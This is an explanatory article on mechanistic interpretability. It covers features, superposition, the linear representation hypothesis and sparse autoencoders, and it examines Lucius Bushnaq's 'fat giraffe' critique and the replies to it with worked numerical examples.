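# The "fat giraffe" critique of mechanistic interpretability and the question of what counts as a feature

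## What interpretability researchers mean by a feature

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the numbers inside a trained neural network, as well as its behaviour, to explain how it gets from its input to its output. Much of this work splits the network's internal activity into units called features and explains the network in terms of them. The "fat giraffe" critique, which the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq put forward in December 2023, holds that the usual methods of splitting can produce units that describe the internal activity well but differ from the quantities the network computes with. The name comes from an imagined network that draws animals. A method might find a unit for "giraffe" or "fat giraffe" in it, although the network computes with size, furriness and tail length.

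Whether the objection succeeds depends on what a feature is, and researchers don't agree on that. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025), a review to which Bushnaq contributed, lists the nature of features among the most significant open questions and describes satisfying formal definitions as elusive.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. Training sets the network's parameters, or weights, which then stay fixed, while the numbers passing through the layers change with every input. An activation vector is the list of numbers at one layer while the network processes one piece of input. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

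Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP block, which transforms the vector of each token separately. Neither block overwrites the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that at any depth the vector is a plain sum:

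h = h₀ + o₁ + o₂ + o₃ + …

Here h₀ is the vector for the token itself and each o is the output of one earlier block. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that all layers use and that does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

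Layers "read" from the stream in a specific sense. A neuron in the next MLP block typically multiplies each entry of the incoming vector by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. With the common function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, its output is ReLU(w·h + c), where w is the neuron's list of weights and c a constant. Suppose now that h is the sum of two parts, x₁d₁ + x₂d₂, in which d₁ and d₂ are fixed directions and x₁ and x₂ measure how strongly each is present. Then

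w·h = x₁(w·d₁) + x₂(w·d₂).

If w points along d₁ and is perpendicular to d₂, the neuron receives x₁ and nothing of x₂. In a single step, it has read one quantity from a vector that carries several. If the weights of all later components are perpendicular to some direction, then, ignoring a rescaling step that most transformers include, activity along that direction can vary with the input without affecting anything downstream.

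### From neurons to directions

The obvious candidate for a unit is the single neuron. Inside an MLP block the nonlinear function acts on each entry of the vector separately, which sets the entries apart from other directions in the space. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. Others respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and in a small language model of their own they found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons are common. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, when GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000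 neurons of GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half the variance in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of them, less than two per cent. The case for single entries is weaker still in the residual stream, because rotating the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

The most influential explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because the directions overlap, activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. This interference does little harm if each feature is present only rarely, since neighbouring features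 are then seldom active together.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress lists of made-up feature values x into fewer numbers, h = Wx, and then recover the original list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). In one version, five features of unequal importance had to fit into two numbers. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of its neighbour's value. A negative b followed by the ReLU can set small false readings like this to zero.

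Superposition in large models is less certain than its popularity suggests. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks, and four years later *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for it because they can arise in other ways. Bricken and colleagues consider a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common kinds of input, A to D, each followed by its own next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network gets A right and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and for B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron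 that stands for "A or B", even though that combination need not match a natural category and the network has no superposition.

Superposition is usually paired with the linear representation hypothesis, which in its basic form says that features are directions and that activation vectors are sums of them:

h ≈ α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + α₃d₃ + …

Each α is the strength of one feature on the input in question. The best-known illustration comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language-processing systems assign to words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". A weak version of the hypothesis says that some concepts are represented this way, and a strong version says that all are. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak version and substantial evidence against the strong one. The hypothesis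 combines several assumptions, which a later section examines separately. The formula often doesn't settle which directions are the features, because the same collection of vectors can be written as sums over quite different lists of directions. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation counts as linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

### Sparse autoencoders

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, researchers would like to recover that set. Neuroscientists and signal-processing researchers were working on this problem in the 1990s, and called it sparse coding or dictionary learning. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and work by Bricken and colleagues applied a simple version of dictionary learning to language models. Both used a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small separate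 network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors of the network under study.

It works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector h with d entries and turns it into a code z with m entries, where m is usually much larger than d:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)

E is a matrix of learned weights, and a and b are learned constants. Most entries of z should come out as exactly zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the entries that did not:

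ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The directions d₁ to dₘ are learned as well, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts everything to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activation vectors:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the true vector and the rebuilt one. The right-hand term penalizes using too much of the dictionary, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

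The subscript 1 in ‖z‖₁ refers to L1, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the number of entries that are not zero. A code of (0, 3, 0, 0.5) has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 3.5. Training works by small adjustments, and L0 does not change when an entry moves from 3 to 2.9. L1 falls with every small reduction, so it serves as a substitute. An autoencoder could lower L1 without making the code any sparser by shrinking all the entries of z and lengthening the directions to compensate, so designers normally fix the length of each direction at one. Even then, the penalty makes the entries smaller than they should be. Many newer designs avoid this by controlling L0 more directly. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, while a JumpReLU autoencoder learns a threshold for each entry and sets entries below their thresholds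 to zero.

Recovering m numbers from d, with m larger than d, is in general impossible because infinitely many codes would rebuild the same vector. Requiring sparsity makes it feasible, since only a few of the m numbers can then be nonzero at once. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They used dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions and looked most closely at one with 4,096.

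Two design decisions by Bricken and colleagues bear on the giraffe dispute. First, they passed over some stronger dictionary-learning methods, partly because they worried that such methods might recover structure the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP block, so it should be able to recover roughly what a layer of the network could. This is a sensible precaution, but a layer may not use everything it could recover. Second, their loss includes only h, ĥ and z, and nothing about what later layers do with the vector. They count this as an advantage because it lets downstream effects serve as an independent check on the result. It also means that the training objective does nothing to steer the dictionary towards the directions that later layers read.

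A latent is one unit of an SAE, consisting of an entry of z and its direction. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they share, or have a language model write a description and then test how well it predicts the latent's activity. Many papers call these units features from the start. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" because "feature" already refers to several different ideas. The distinction is also useful because researchers still have to show that a given latent is a feature.

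### Three uses of one word

Part of the confusion is about where a feature is located. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) reports that the word is applied to single neurons, to directions and to the nodes of circuits (parts of a network that jointly produce some behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that it can also mean something outside the network, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and proposes separating the vehicle of a representation (the direction) from its content (the bridge). In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) similarly use "feature" for a number inside the network and "concept" for a property describable in words.

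Clarifying the vocabulary in this way helps, but it doesn't settle the giraffe dispute, which is about what a unit must do to count as a feature. The literature has three standards for this.

The least demanding sense of "feature" comes from theoretical work, which assumes that features exist. Elhage and colleagues had no independent way of knowing the true features of any real task, so they made some up for their toy experiment with the pentagon. Each feature was a number that was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the network received these numbers directly as its input. The experiment shows how a network stores features it is given, but it cannot show that a language model contains such features.

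In everyday practice, a feature is a salient property of the input that the model represents and that a researcher can manipulate inside the model. Barez and colleagues adopt a definition of this type, in which a feature is a geometric structure among the activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally influences it. The standard example, which Peng and colleagues retell, is a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction that researchers at the AI company Anthropic found with an SAE. By manipulating it, they produced a chatbot that brought the bridge up in its responses. Such units can be useful whatever else is true of them, and this is the sense in which SAEs have most clearly found features.

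In the most ambitious use of the term, a feature is a basic variable of the algorithm that the network carries out. This use draws on a comparison with reverse engineering software, which Olah (2022) sets out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A compiler turns source code with named variables into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without those names. Someone trying to recover a readable program from the binary has the instructions and can watch the computer's memory while they run. In a neural network, the parameters correspond to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the memory, and the neurons or feature directions to the variables.

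The comparison also explains why features matter. People can understand a large program because its code is a short description of all its behaviour. Listing what it does on every possible input would not work, because there are far too many inputs, and the same is true of a network. To use the code, a reader has to know what the variables are. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, which depends on how the rest of the program uses them. A reverse engineer therefore has to divide the memory into the right pieces before the instructions make sense, and Olah argues that an interpretability researcher has to do the same with activations. A "car detector" seems to him like a real unit and a "car and cat detector" like an arbitrary mixture, and he wants a definition that can distinguish them.

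No proposed definition quite captures the idea of a feature as a basic variable of a network's computation. Elhage and colleagues first considered any function of the input, which would include the car-and-cat mixture, and then any property that humans understand, which would leave out whatever a network may have discovered before we did. They tentatively settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. This definition may also be too broad, since a network with spare neurons could perhaps dedicate one to every common combination of properties. Basic variables also need not match human concepts. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that even if a network manipulated only directions in superposition, many of them might correspond to no interpretable concept. Yet some of the field's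 largest hopes depend on features being basic variables. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes "enumerative safety", in which a complete list of a model's features could be used to guarantee that it will not, for instance, deceive. Such a guarantee would be hard to support if the model's computation did not run on the listed features.

The software comparison shows how something could be a feature in the everyday sense but not in the ambitious one. An engineer might have recordings of a printing program's memory but not its instructions. The program stores the width and height of the page as two variables. The pairs 210 by 297 millimetres and 148 by 210 appear very often in the recordings, so the engineer draws up a catalogue with entries for "A4", "A5" and a few others. The catalogue is short and fits the recordings almost perfectly. Writing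 the A4 entry into memory even makes the program print an A4 page. But no instruction refers to A4. The instructions read width and height, and they would work just as well for a page 200 millimetres square, which has no entry in the catalogue.

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They remained agnostic, but noted that similar features turned up in different models. The giraffe critique raises the same question of whether a method that finds salient properties one can manipulate inside a network has found the variables the network computes with.

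## The animal-drawing thought experiment and the first replies

Lucius Bushnaq made the argument on 2 December 2023, in a comment under *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue between AI safety researchers. Much of the dialogue concerned what share of a network's performance an explanation has to cover before it is useful. A sceptical participant thought the share was about 99 per cent for large models, far more than existing explanations covered. A more hopeful one suggested that models might look messy inside because of superposition, in which case very good sparse autoencoders could clear up some of the mess, but conceded that this might be naive.

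One commenter defended autoencoders because they leave only a few variables active on any given input. Bushnaq objected that a good summary of a layer is a fixed list of variables that is shorter than the list of neurons and still describes the layer on every input, whereas an autoencoder produces a longer list. He also doubted that superposition was real. The commenter replied that if a dictionary has 16 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, and half of them are interpretable, then the layer seems to hold eight interpretable directions for every dimension, as one would expect under superposition. Bushnaq invented the animal-drawing network as a counterexample to this inference.

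### The argument step by step

1. A transformer draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers process a request such as "draw me a giraffe" and reduce it to fifty numbers, which stand for properties like furriness, size and length of tail.
2. The next thirty layers draw the animal from these fifty numbers. They carry out purely geometric procedures, and nothing in them refers to giraffes.
3. A researcher who doesn't know this trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream in the second half of the network. The training requests cover a great many animals, far more than fifty and more than the stream has dimensions.
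4. The latents come out as individual animals, such as "giraffe" and "elephant".
5. The researcher enlarges the dictionary, and narrower latents such as "fat giraffe" appear.
6. The researcher now has more interpretable latents than the stream has dimensions, and concludes that the network is computing with a huge number of animal variables in superposition. In fact it is computing with fifty variables, which fit into the stream without overlapping at all.

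Bushnaq concluded that a dictionary of interpretable latents shows only that sparse sums of those latents fit the activations, not that the network computes with them. The argument allows for the network having a concept of a giraffe somewhere, since the first thirty layers have to turn the word into suitable numbers. But once the drawing starts, only the numbers for furriness, tail length and so on remain. To understand how the network draws, one has to look at what the later layers do with those numbers.

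The same comment gives a second example, an image-processing network with one variable for how tree-like something is and another for its size. An autoencoder might return latents for "bush" (moderately tree-like and small), "fir" (very tree-like and large) and "house" (large and not tree-like). With a larger dictionary, it might separate checkerberry bushes from honeyberry bushes because they differ in size. All of these latents would make sense to a person, but the network would have only two variables.

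### The unicorn test

The thought experiment includes a test that distinguishes the two descriptions of the network. Someone sets the fifty variables by hand to the values a unicorn would have, and the network draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained no unicorns and its first thirty layers could never have produced those values. The fifty variables already account for this drawing, which no list of animals would include, so Bushnaq considered the network's algorithm more general than a cleverly compressed table of animals.

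The test is stricter than the usual way of checking a latent, which is to write the latent into the residual stream and see whether the output changes as expected. Writing in "giraffe" would make the network draw a giraffe under either description, just as writing in the A4 entry made the imagined printing program print an A4 page. However, a researcher can run the unicorn test only after finding good candidates for the underlying variables, and in the thought experiment Bushnaq stipulated both the variables and the outcome. The test shows how the two descriptions differ, but it is not evidence about any real network.

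Bushnaq also had a general reason to expect networks to use variables like the fifty. He argued that good summary variables combine freely. Physicists, for example, describe a gas by its temperature and volume. Any value of one can occur with any value of the other, and knowing one reveals nothing about the other, so two such numbers can describe a very large range of states. But both always have a value, which makes them the opposite of sparse, and a method that looks for sparse units will tend to miss them. Bushnaq therefore thought that sparse dictionaries were almost designed to miss the variables of an algorithm that generalises well.

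He added that sparse variables share a lot of information with one another, which makes them redundant and easy to compress. This overstates how much they share. Suppose every request is for exactly one of a thousand equally common animals, and each animal has a variable that is either on or off. The variables hold about 11.4 bits of information counted separately and about 10 bits together, so they share only about 1.4 bits. They are easy to compress because each is almost always off. Independent variables that are rarely on are easy to compress for the same reason. Variables can therefore be sparse and still occur in any combination, and the first major reply to Bushnaq depended on this.

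### What composed latents cost

In step 4 of the argument, Bushnaq guessed that the autoencoder would return whole animals. A smaller example shows why this guess was reasonable. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) had already used coloured shapes, an example borrowed from a 1989 neuroscience discussion, to contrast a code that has one neuron for each colour-shape pair with one that represents colour and shape separately. The same example can be used to calculate what a sparse autoencoder gains by combining colour and shape.

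Suppose there are ten colours and ten shapes. Each has its own direction of length 1, and all twenty directions are at right angles. The activation vector for a red triangle is the sum of the two directions involved:

h = r + t

The vector for a red triangle, r + t, has length √2 (about 1.41) by Pythagoras. A dictionary with separate latents rebuilds it with "red" and "triangle" each active at strength 1. Designers fix the length of dictionary directions at 1, so a composed latent for "red triangle" has direction (r + t)/√2 and must be active at strength √2 to rebuild the vector.

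| | Separate latents | Composed latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active per item (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of their strengths (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Latents needed in the dictionary | 20 | 100 |

The two dictionaries have the same reconstruction error, but the composed one has a lower L1 penalty. Its larger size doesn't increase the loss, because inactive latents add nothing to it. Training therefore favours the composed latents whenever the dictionary has room for all of them, even if the network itself only uses colour and shape separately.

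A composed latent has to stay silent for red circles and blue triangles, or the saving disappears, and an ordinary encoder can manage this. In the following formula the constant at the end acts as a threshold:

z = ReLU(√2 (r + t)·h − √2)

For a red triangle, (r + t)·h is 2 and the latent is active at √2, as required. The dot product is 1 for a red circle or a blue triangle and 0 for a blue circle, and the output is zero in all three cases.

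The advantage of composing grows with the number of variables. If a vector is the sum of k perpendicular parts of strength 1, separate latents have a total L1 of k, while a single composed latent has an L1 of √k. For a giraffe with fifty such parts, composing reduces L1 from 50 to about 7.1 and L0 from 50 to 1. Bushnaq's guess about the autoencoder is therefore correct if there is a latent to spare for every animal, which requires the data to contain a manageable number of animals. The composed latents are efficient because the requests cover only a tiny part of what the network could draw. Fifty properties with two settings each allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, too many for any dictionary to list.

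Designs that control L0 directly, such as TopK, don't remove the incentive to compose, since in the coloured-shapes example composing saves half of the L0 and only 29 per cent of the L1. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about L0 and describes a side effect called absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one in some contexts. For example, a dictionary could contain both "red" and "red triangle", with "red" active for everything red except triangles. Someone who inspected the "red" latent would find an odd gap that wouldn't exist in the network's own variable for red, if it had one.

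Researchers often know the effect from a similar example involving coloured shapes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls it feature composition and illustrates it with "red" and "triangle" merging into "red triangle". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, while a large one might have nine, one for each combination.

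Real features also vary in strength. A composed latent along r + t can rebuild a red triangle by itself only when red and triangle are equally strong. Suppose the triangle is pale, with red at 0.5 and triangle at 1. Separate latents rebuild it with an L1 of 1.5, while a "red triangle" latent at 0.71 and a "triangle" latent at 0.5 rebuild it with an L1 of about 1.21. Composing still lowers the L1 penalty, but L0 is now 2 in both cases. To get L0 back down to 1, the dictionary would need another latent for this shade. With five typical proportions for every pair, the hundred composed latents become five hundred. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, predicts that autoencoders will use spare latents in this way, and that researchers will then have to deal with many combinations that differ only slightly in meaning.

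Composed latents can also be correct. Olah points out that if a code has one variable per colour-shape combination, a neuron reading from it can easily respond to black circles and white triangles but not to white circles or black triangles. A neuron reading from separate colours and shapes can't do this in one step. It computes a weighted sum, so its totals for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same number as its totals for a white circle and a black triangle, and the first two can't both be above a threshold while the other two are below it. If a network's later layers need such distinctions, it is useful for the network to compute the combinations, and "red triangle" would then be one of its variables. Bushnaq himself later described a network with a thousand animals in which some circuits use the animals and others use their attributes.

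Olah also mentions the opposite mistake. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. If a network had only pair variables, a probe for "red" would succeed even though the network has no variable for red, because red is the sum of ten of the pairs. The kind of error a researcher makes therefore depends on the method, since a sparse autoencoder can make separate variables look like pairs and a probe can do the reverse.

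### Many tasks and a limited dictionary

The composed dictionary for coloured shapes is five times as large as the separate one. The most substantial reply to Bushnaq came from a commenter who writes as nostalgebraist, who called the critique thought-provoking but argued that an animal-drawing network is a poor stand-in for a language model. The network does the same thing on every input and needs only fifty variables to do it, fewer than the number of latents in any reasonable dictionary, so it has no sparsity for an autoencoder to find.

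A language model performs a huge number of tasks, but roughly one on any given input. Each task may have its own set of freely combining variables, like the fifty for drawing. A list of all the variables for all the tasks would be far longer than the activation vector, and longer than the dictionary too. It would also waste room on nonsensical combinations, such as the height of an animal being drawn together with the grammatical mood of a Latin sentence. The network can avoid this waste by reusing the same dimensions for different tasks. The variables for drawing can then combine as freely as temperature and volume during drawing and still be absent from nearly all text, so the claim that good summary variables cannot be sparse is wrong.

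Olah had described a similar trade-off a few months earlier. A layer that can hold m bits can represent at most m features if they can occur in any combination, but exponentially many if no two ever occur together. If only a few features occur at a time, the limit is somewhere in between.

According to nostalgebraist, when an autoencoder is trained on such a model, the sparsity penalty favours composed latents, as before, but these take up more of the dictionary, which all tasks must share. An autoencoder that could represent drawing with either 50 latents that are active together or 1,000 latents for individual animals may end up with the 50, because the dictionary doesn't have room for 1,000 latents per task.

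We can test this with the coloured shapes. Suppose a model performs fifty tasks, each with ten "colours" and ten "shapes" of its own. Separate latents for every colour and shape take up 1,000 places in the dictionary, and composed latents for every pair take up 5,000. If the dictionary has exactly 1,000 places, composed latents can cover ten tasks completely, or twenty of the hundred pairs in every task. Either way, the autoencoder rebuilds four fifths of the items poorly or not at all. Each item it misses entirely adds 2 to the loss, the squared length of the item's vector. Composing reduces L1 by 0.59 per item, which lowers the loss by only 0.06 if the penalty weight λ is 0.1. Separate latents therefore give a much lower loss, as nostalgebraist expected.

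With 5,000 places, the size limit no longer favors separate features, and the composed dictionary has the lower loss in all fifty tasks. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* that two sets of n features give n² pairs but only 2n separate features. Representing every pair therefore takes many more places as n grows, so they expected autoencoders to recover the separate features when n is large. When n is 2, there are four pairs and four separate features, so limiting the dictionary's size does not favor the separate features.

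Most of the interesting cases lie between the two extremes, where task frequency matters as much as dictionary size. An autoencoder might already have separate latents for a common task, none for a rare task, and room for one more. It could add a "red triangle" latent for the common task, which would reduce the loss by 0.59λ on one in a hundred of that task's items. Or it could add a latent for one colour of the rare task, which would remove a squared error of 1 but add a penalty of λ on one in ten of that task's items. With λ at 0.1, the average reduction is about 0.0006 per item of the common task and 0.09 per item of the rare one, so the "red triangle" latent lowers the total loss more once the common task is more than about 150 times as frequent as the rare one. With λ at 0.01, that threshold rises to about 1,700 times.

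Ratios of this size are normal in ordinary text. The frequencies of English prose and Latin grammar exercises may well differ by more. So a dictionary can be too small to cover everything a model does and still contain many composed latents for the things the model does most. Till illustrated the same problem with two frequent features, one rare feature and an autoencoder with three latents. If the sparsity penalty is strong enough and the third feature rare enough, the third latent represents the combination of the two frequent features, and the rare feature is missing from the dictionary. A lower penalty might bring it back but would reduce sparsity, and Till doubted that any setting avoids both problems.

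Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, offer a formal version of this competition. They treat training as a choice of how many latents nᵢ to give to each feature i, when feature i occurs with probability pᵢ and leaves a loss of Lᵢ(nᵢ):

total loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

If each feature is either absent or present at a fixed strength, it needs only one latent. The best way to allocate N latents is then to give one to each of the N most common features, and a larger dictionary only adds rarer ones. But a feature in the model can also have several dimensions, and the loss for that feature may keep falling as more latents divide it more finely. In the terms of nostalgebraist's reply, a whole drawing task could be such a feature.

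The outcome depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the i-th most common feature fall in proportion to i^−(1+α), and let the loss on a single feature fall in proportion to n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is larger than α, the gains from subdividing a feature run out quickly, and the number of features the autoencoder discovers grows in proportion to the size of its dictionary. This is the favourable case for nostalgebraist. If β is smaller than α, latents accumulate on common features, and the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero. In one simulation with β far below α, a single common feature of this type was enough to limit an autoencoder with 100 million latents to finding 3 million features.

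Michaud and colleagues don't know which case describes real models, because nobody has measured the true frequencies of features or the shapes they take. In some of their small experiments, where the points also varied in distance from the origin, the autoencoders stopped subdividing early, which they consider the most hopeful sign. Their model also assumes that every latent belongs to just one feature and that different features are at right angles, which they admit is false in practice. They treat nostalgebraist's reply as possible, but nobody has checked whether its conditions hold.

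The size of real dictionaries doesn't settle the matter either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions one with 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, of which about 12 million are ever active. The unused latents may mean that room was not the limiting factor, or that training failed to make use of them. We also don't know how many variables the model has, so we can't tell whether 12 million is few or many.

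Everyone in the debate agrees that a dictionary of unlimited size would be bad. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* notes that a wide enough dictionary could have one latent for every data point, and compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so fails to grasp what a number system is for. A commenter under Till's post argued that such a dictionary would reconstruct the data perfectly and be perfectly sparse, but would discard all the structure in the data. Till replied that the sparsity would not be quite perfect, because a latent for one input would also respond to similar inputs unless all the vectors had the same length. The commenter thought that at practical sizes it was still better to split features too much than too little, since researchers can trace circuits through units that are smaller than necessary.

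One response builds nostalgebraist's pressure into training. A Matryoshka autoencoder contains a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activations using only its own latents. If the smallest has only twenty places for coloured shapes, it can do well only by using separate latents for colour and shape, however large the full dictionary is. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports less composition and much less absorption than in other designs at an L0 of 40, with slightly worse reconstruction. The method changes the autoencoder's training objective but still doesn't account for which variables the network's later layers use.

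### Structure in the data and structure in the network

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher in the thread, restated the worry as a testable claim that an autoencoder might be picking up structure in the data rather than structure the network has learned. Photographs of trees resemble one another in many ways, so their activation vectors might cluster even in a network with no concept of a tree. The autoencoder would find the cluster and return a "tree" latent. Marks accepted this as a valid criticism. He and his collaborators had already trained autoencoders on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, to see how much structure comes from the data alone.

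He also gave two theoretical reasons to expect that autoencoders mostly find what the network has learned. The first is that training gives a network ample opportunity to learn the correlations in its data and form concepts around them. A language model is trained to predict the next token, and almost any regularity in text can help with that. If so, few clusters in the activations would correspond to nothing the model has learned.

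This is plausible for language models, but it doesn't fully answer Bushnaq's example. The drawing network has learned about giraffes, because its first thirty layers turn the word into the right fifty numbers, which a network with random weights would not do. That learning produces the cluster of giraffe vectors in the second half, but the layers that do the drawing don't use "giraffe" as a unit. An autoencoder could therefore pass Marks's test by finding something the network has learned, and still fail Bushnaq's because the later layers don't compute with it.

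Marks's other reason is that autoencoders gain more from learning clusters that combine with each other. Suppose that the activations form five clusters, centred on w, x, y, z and y + z, and that the autoencoder has only two latents. It does best to learn y and z, because it can then also reconstruct the cluster at y + z. Marks suspected that clusters which merely reflect the data would be less likely to combine in this way, so an autoencoder would tend to neglect them.

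Suppose the five clusters are equally common and w, x, y and z are perpendicular and of length 1. By the same arithmetic as before, a third and a fourth latent go to w and x, since each removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of λ. If there is a fifth latent, the only remaining way to lower the loss is to give y + z its own latent, which reduces the penalty by 0.59λ, so the autoencoder learns the combination after all.

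## What a feature-based account has to assume

Bushnaq's critics argued that an autoencoder of limited size would tend to find the variables a network really uses. This requires the network to have variables that an autoencoder can find. In a later post, Bushnaq listed four assumptions behind this: a network has elementary features, each feature is a single number, a projection recovers that number from the activation vector, and the vector is the sum of all the features. In practice, researchers usually add a fifth assumption, that people can understand the features one by one.

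| Assumption | Formula or test | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A description in terms of the units is much shorter than the list of weights and still predicts what the network does on new inputs | Behaviour that comes from the whole network, with no part that stands for it |
| Single numbers | The value of feature i on input x is one number, αᵢ(x) | A quantity like the time of day, which needs a position on a circle |
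| Projection | αᵢ(x) ≈ wᵢ·h(x) for some fixed wᵢ | A quantity stored as the size of an entry regardless of its sign |
| Sum | h(x) ≈ α₁(x)d₁ + α₂(x)d₂ + …, over all the features | Two sets of features that each account for the whole vector |
| Intelligibility | A person can say what αᵢ stands for, well enough to predict it | A counter inside some internal procedure |

The existence of units is the hardest of these to test, since any network has many possible descriptions. The post *in search of natural features* builds on a proposal by Stefan Heimersheim and Francisco Ferreira to check which structure a network error-corrects. If later layers protect some differences between activation vectors and let others fade, the protected ones are better candidates for the network's own units. The post turns this idea into a score that can be computed for any direction. The score can rank candidate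 directions, but using it assumes that the units are directions.

### Why each assumption needs its own support

A network could have units that each take several numbers to describe. For example, it might store the time of day as a position on a circle, which takes two coordinates, because a single number would have to jump at midnight. Such units may be common. The interpretability company Goodfire reports that most concepts in the vision models it studied have several dimensions.

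A single number may not be readable by projection. Suppose a network stores the emphasis of a sentence along one direction, with a positive sign for praise and a negative sign for complaint. If a neuron's weights w give 2 for emphatic praise, they give −2 for equally emphatic complaint, so no projection gives the emphasis itself. Two neurons can recover it together, as ReLU(w·h) + ReLU(−w·h), so later layers can use the emphasis, but only after this extra step.

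Bushnaq thought that researchers often go from reading features by projection to treating a vector as the sum of its features, without noticing the extra assumption. The imagined printing program stores the size of a page as h = (width, height). Suppose one instruction reads the width, another reads the height, and a third reads width + height to work out the length of a border. A projection recovers each of these three numbers exactly. But width × (1, 0) + height × (0, 1) already equals h, so adding a term for the border would give a different vector.

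The sum assumption also doesn't guarantee that a projection can recover a feature's strength. Elhage and colleagues wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible", so that a neuron in the next layer can select them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the claim that features add up from the claim that a projection can read them. In the toy networks with opposite arrows, for example, let two features share one dimension, with at most one present at a time, so that h = z₁ − z₂. The sum holds exactly. A projection with weight b returns b when the first feature has strength 1 and −b when the second does, but a correct reading of the first feature would be 1 and 0. The best available weight, ½, gives an error of ½ in both cases.

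A ReLU would repair this small example by setting the negative reading to zero. But Garg and colleagues show that, in general, adding a constant and a nonlinear function to each projection does not greatly increase the number of features a layer can hold. Their main result concerns a layer with m features, of which at most k are active at once. If later layers could use any decoding method, on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions would be enough, by classical results. If they have to recover each feature with a projection, k² log m dimensions are enough and nearly that many, (k²/log k) log(m/k), are necessary. Increasing the number of active features from ten to twenty therefore roughly doubles the required dimensions in the first case and multiplies them by three or four in the second.

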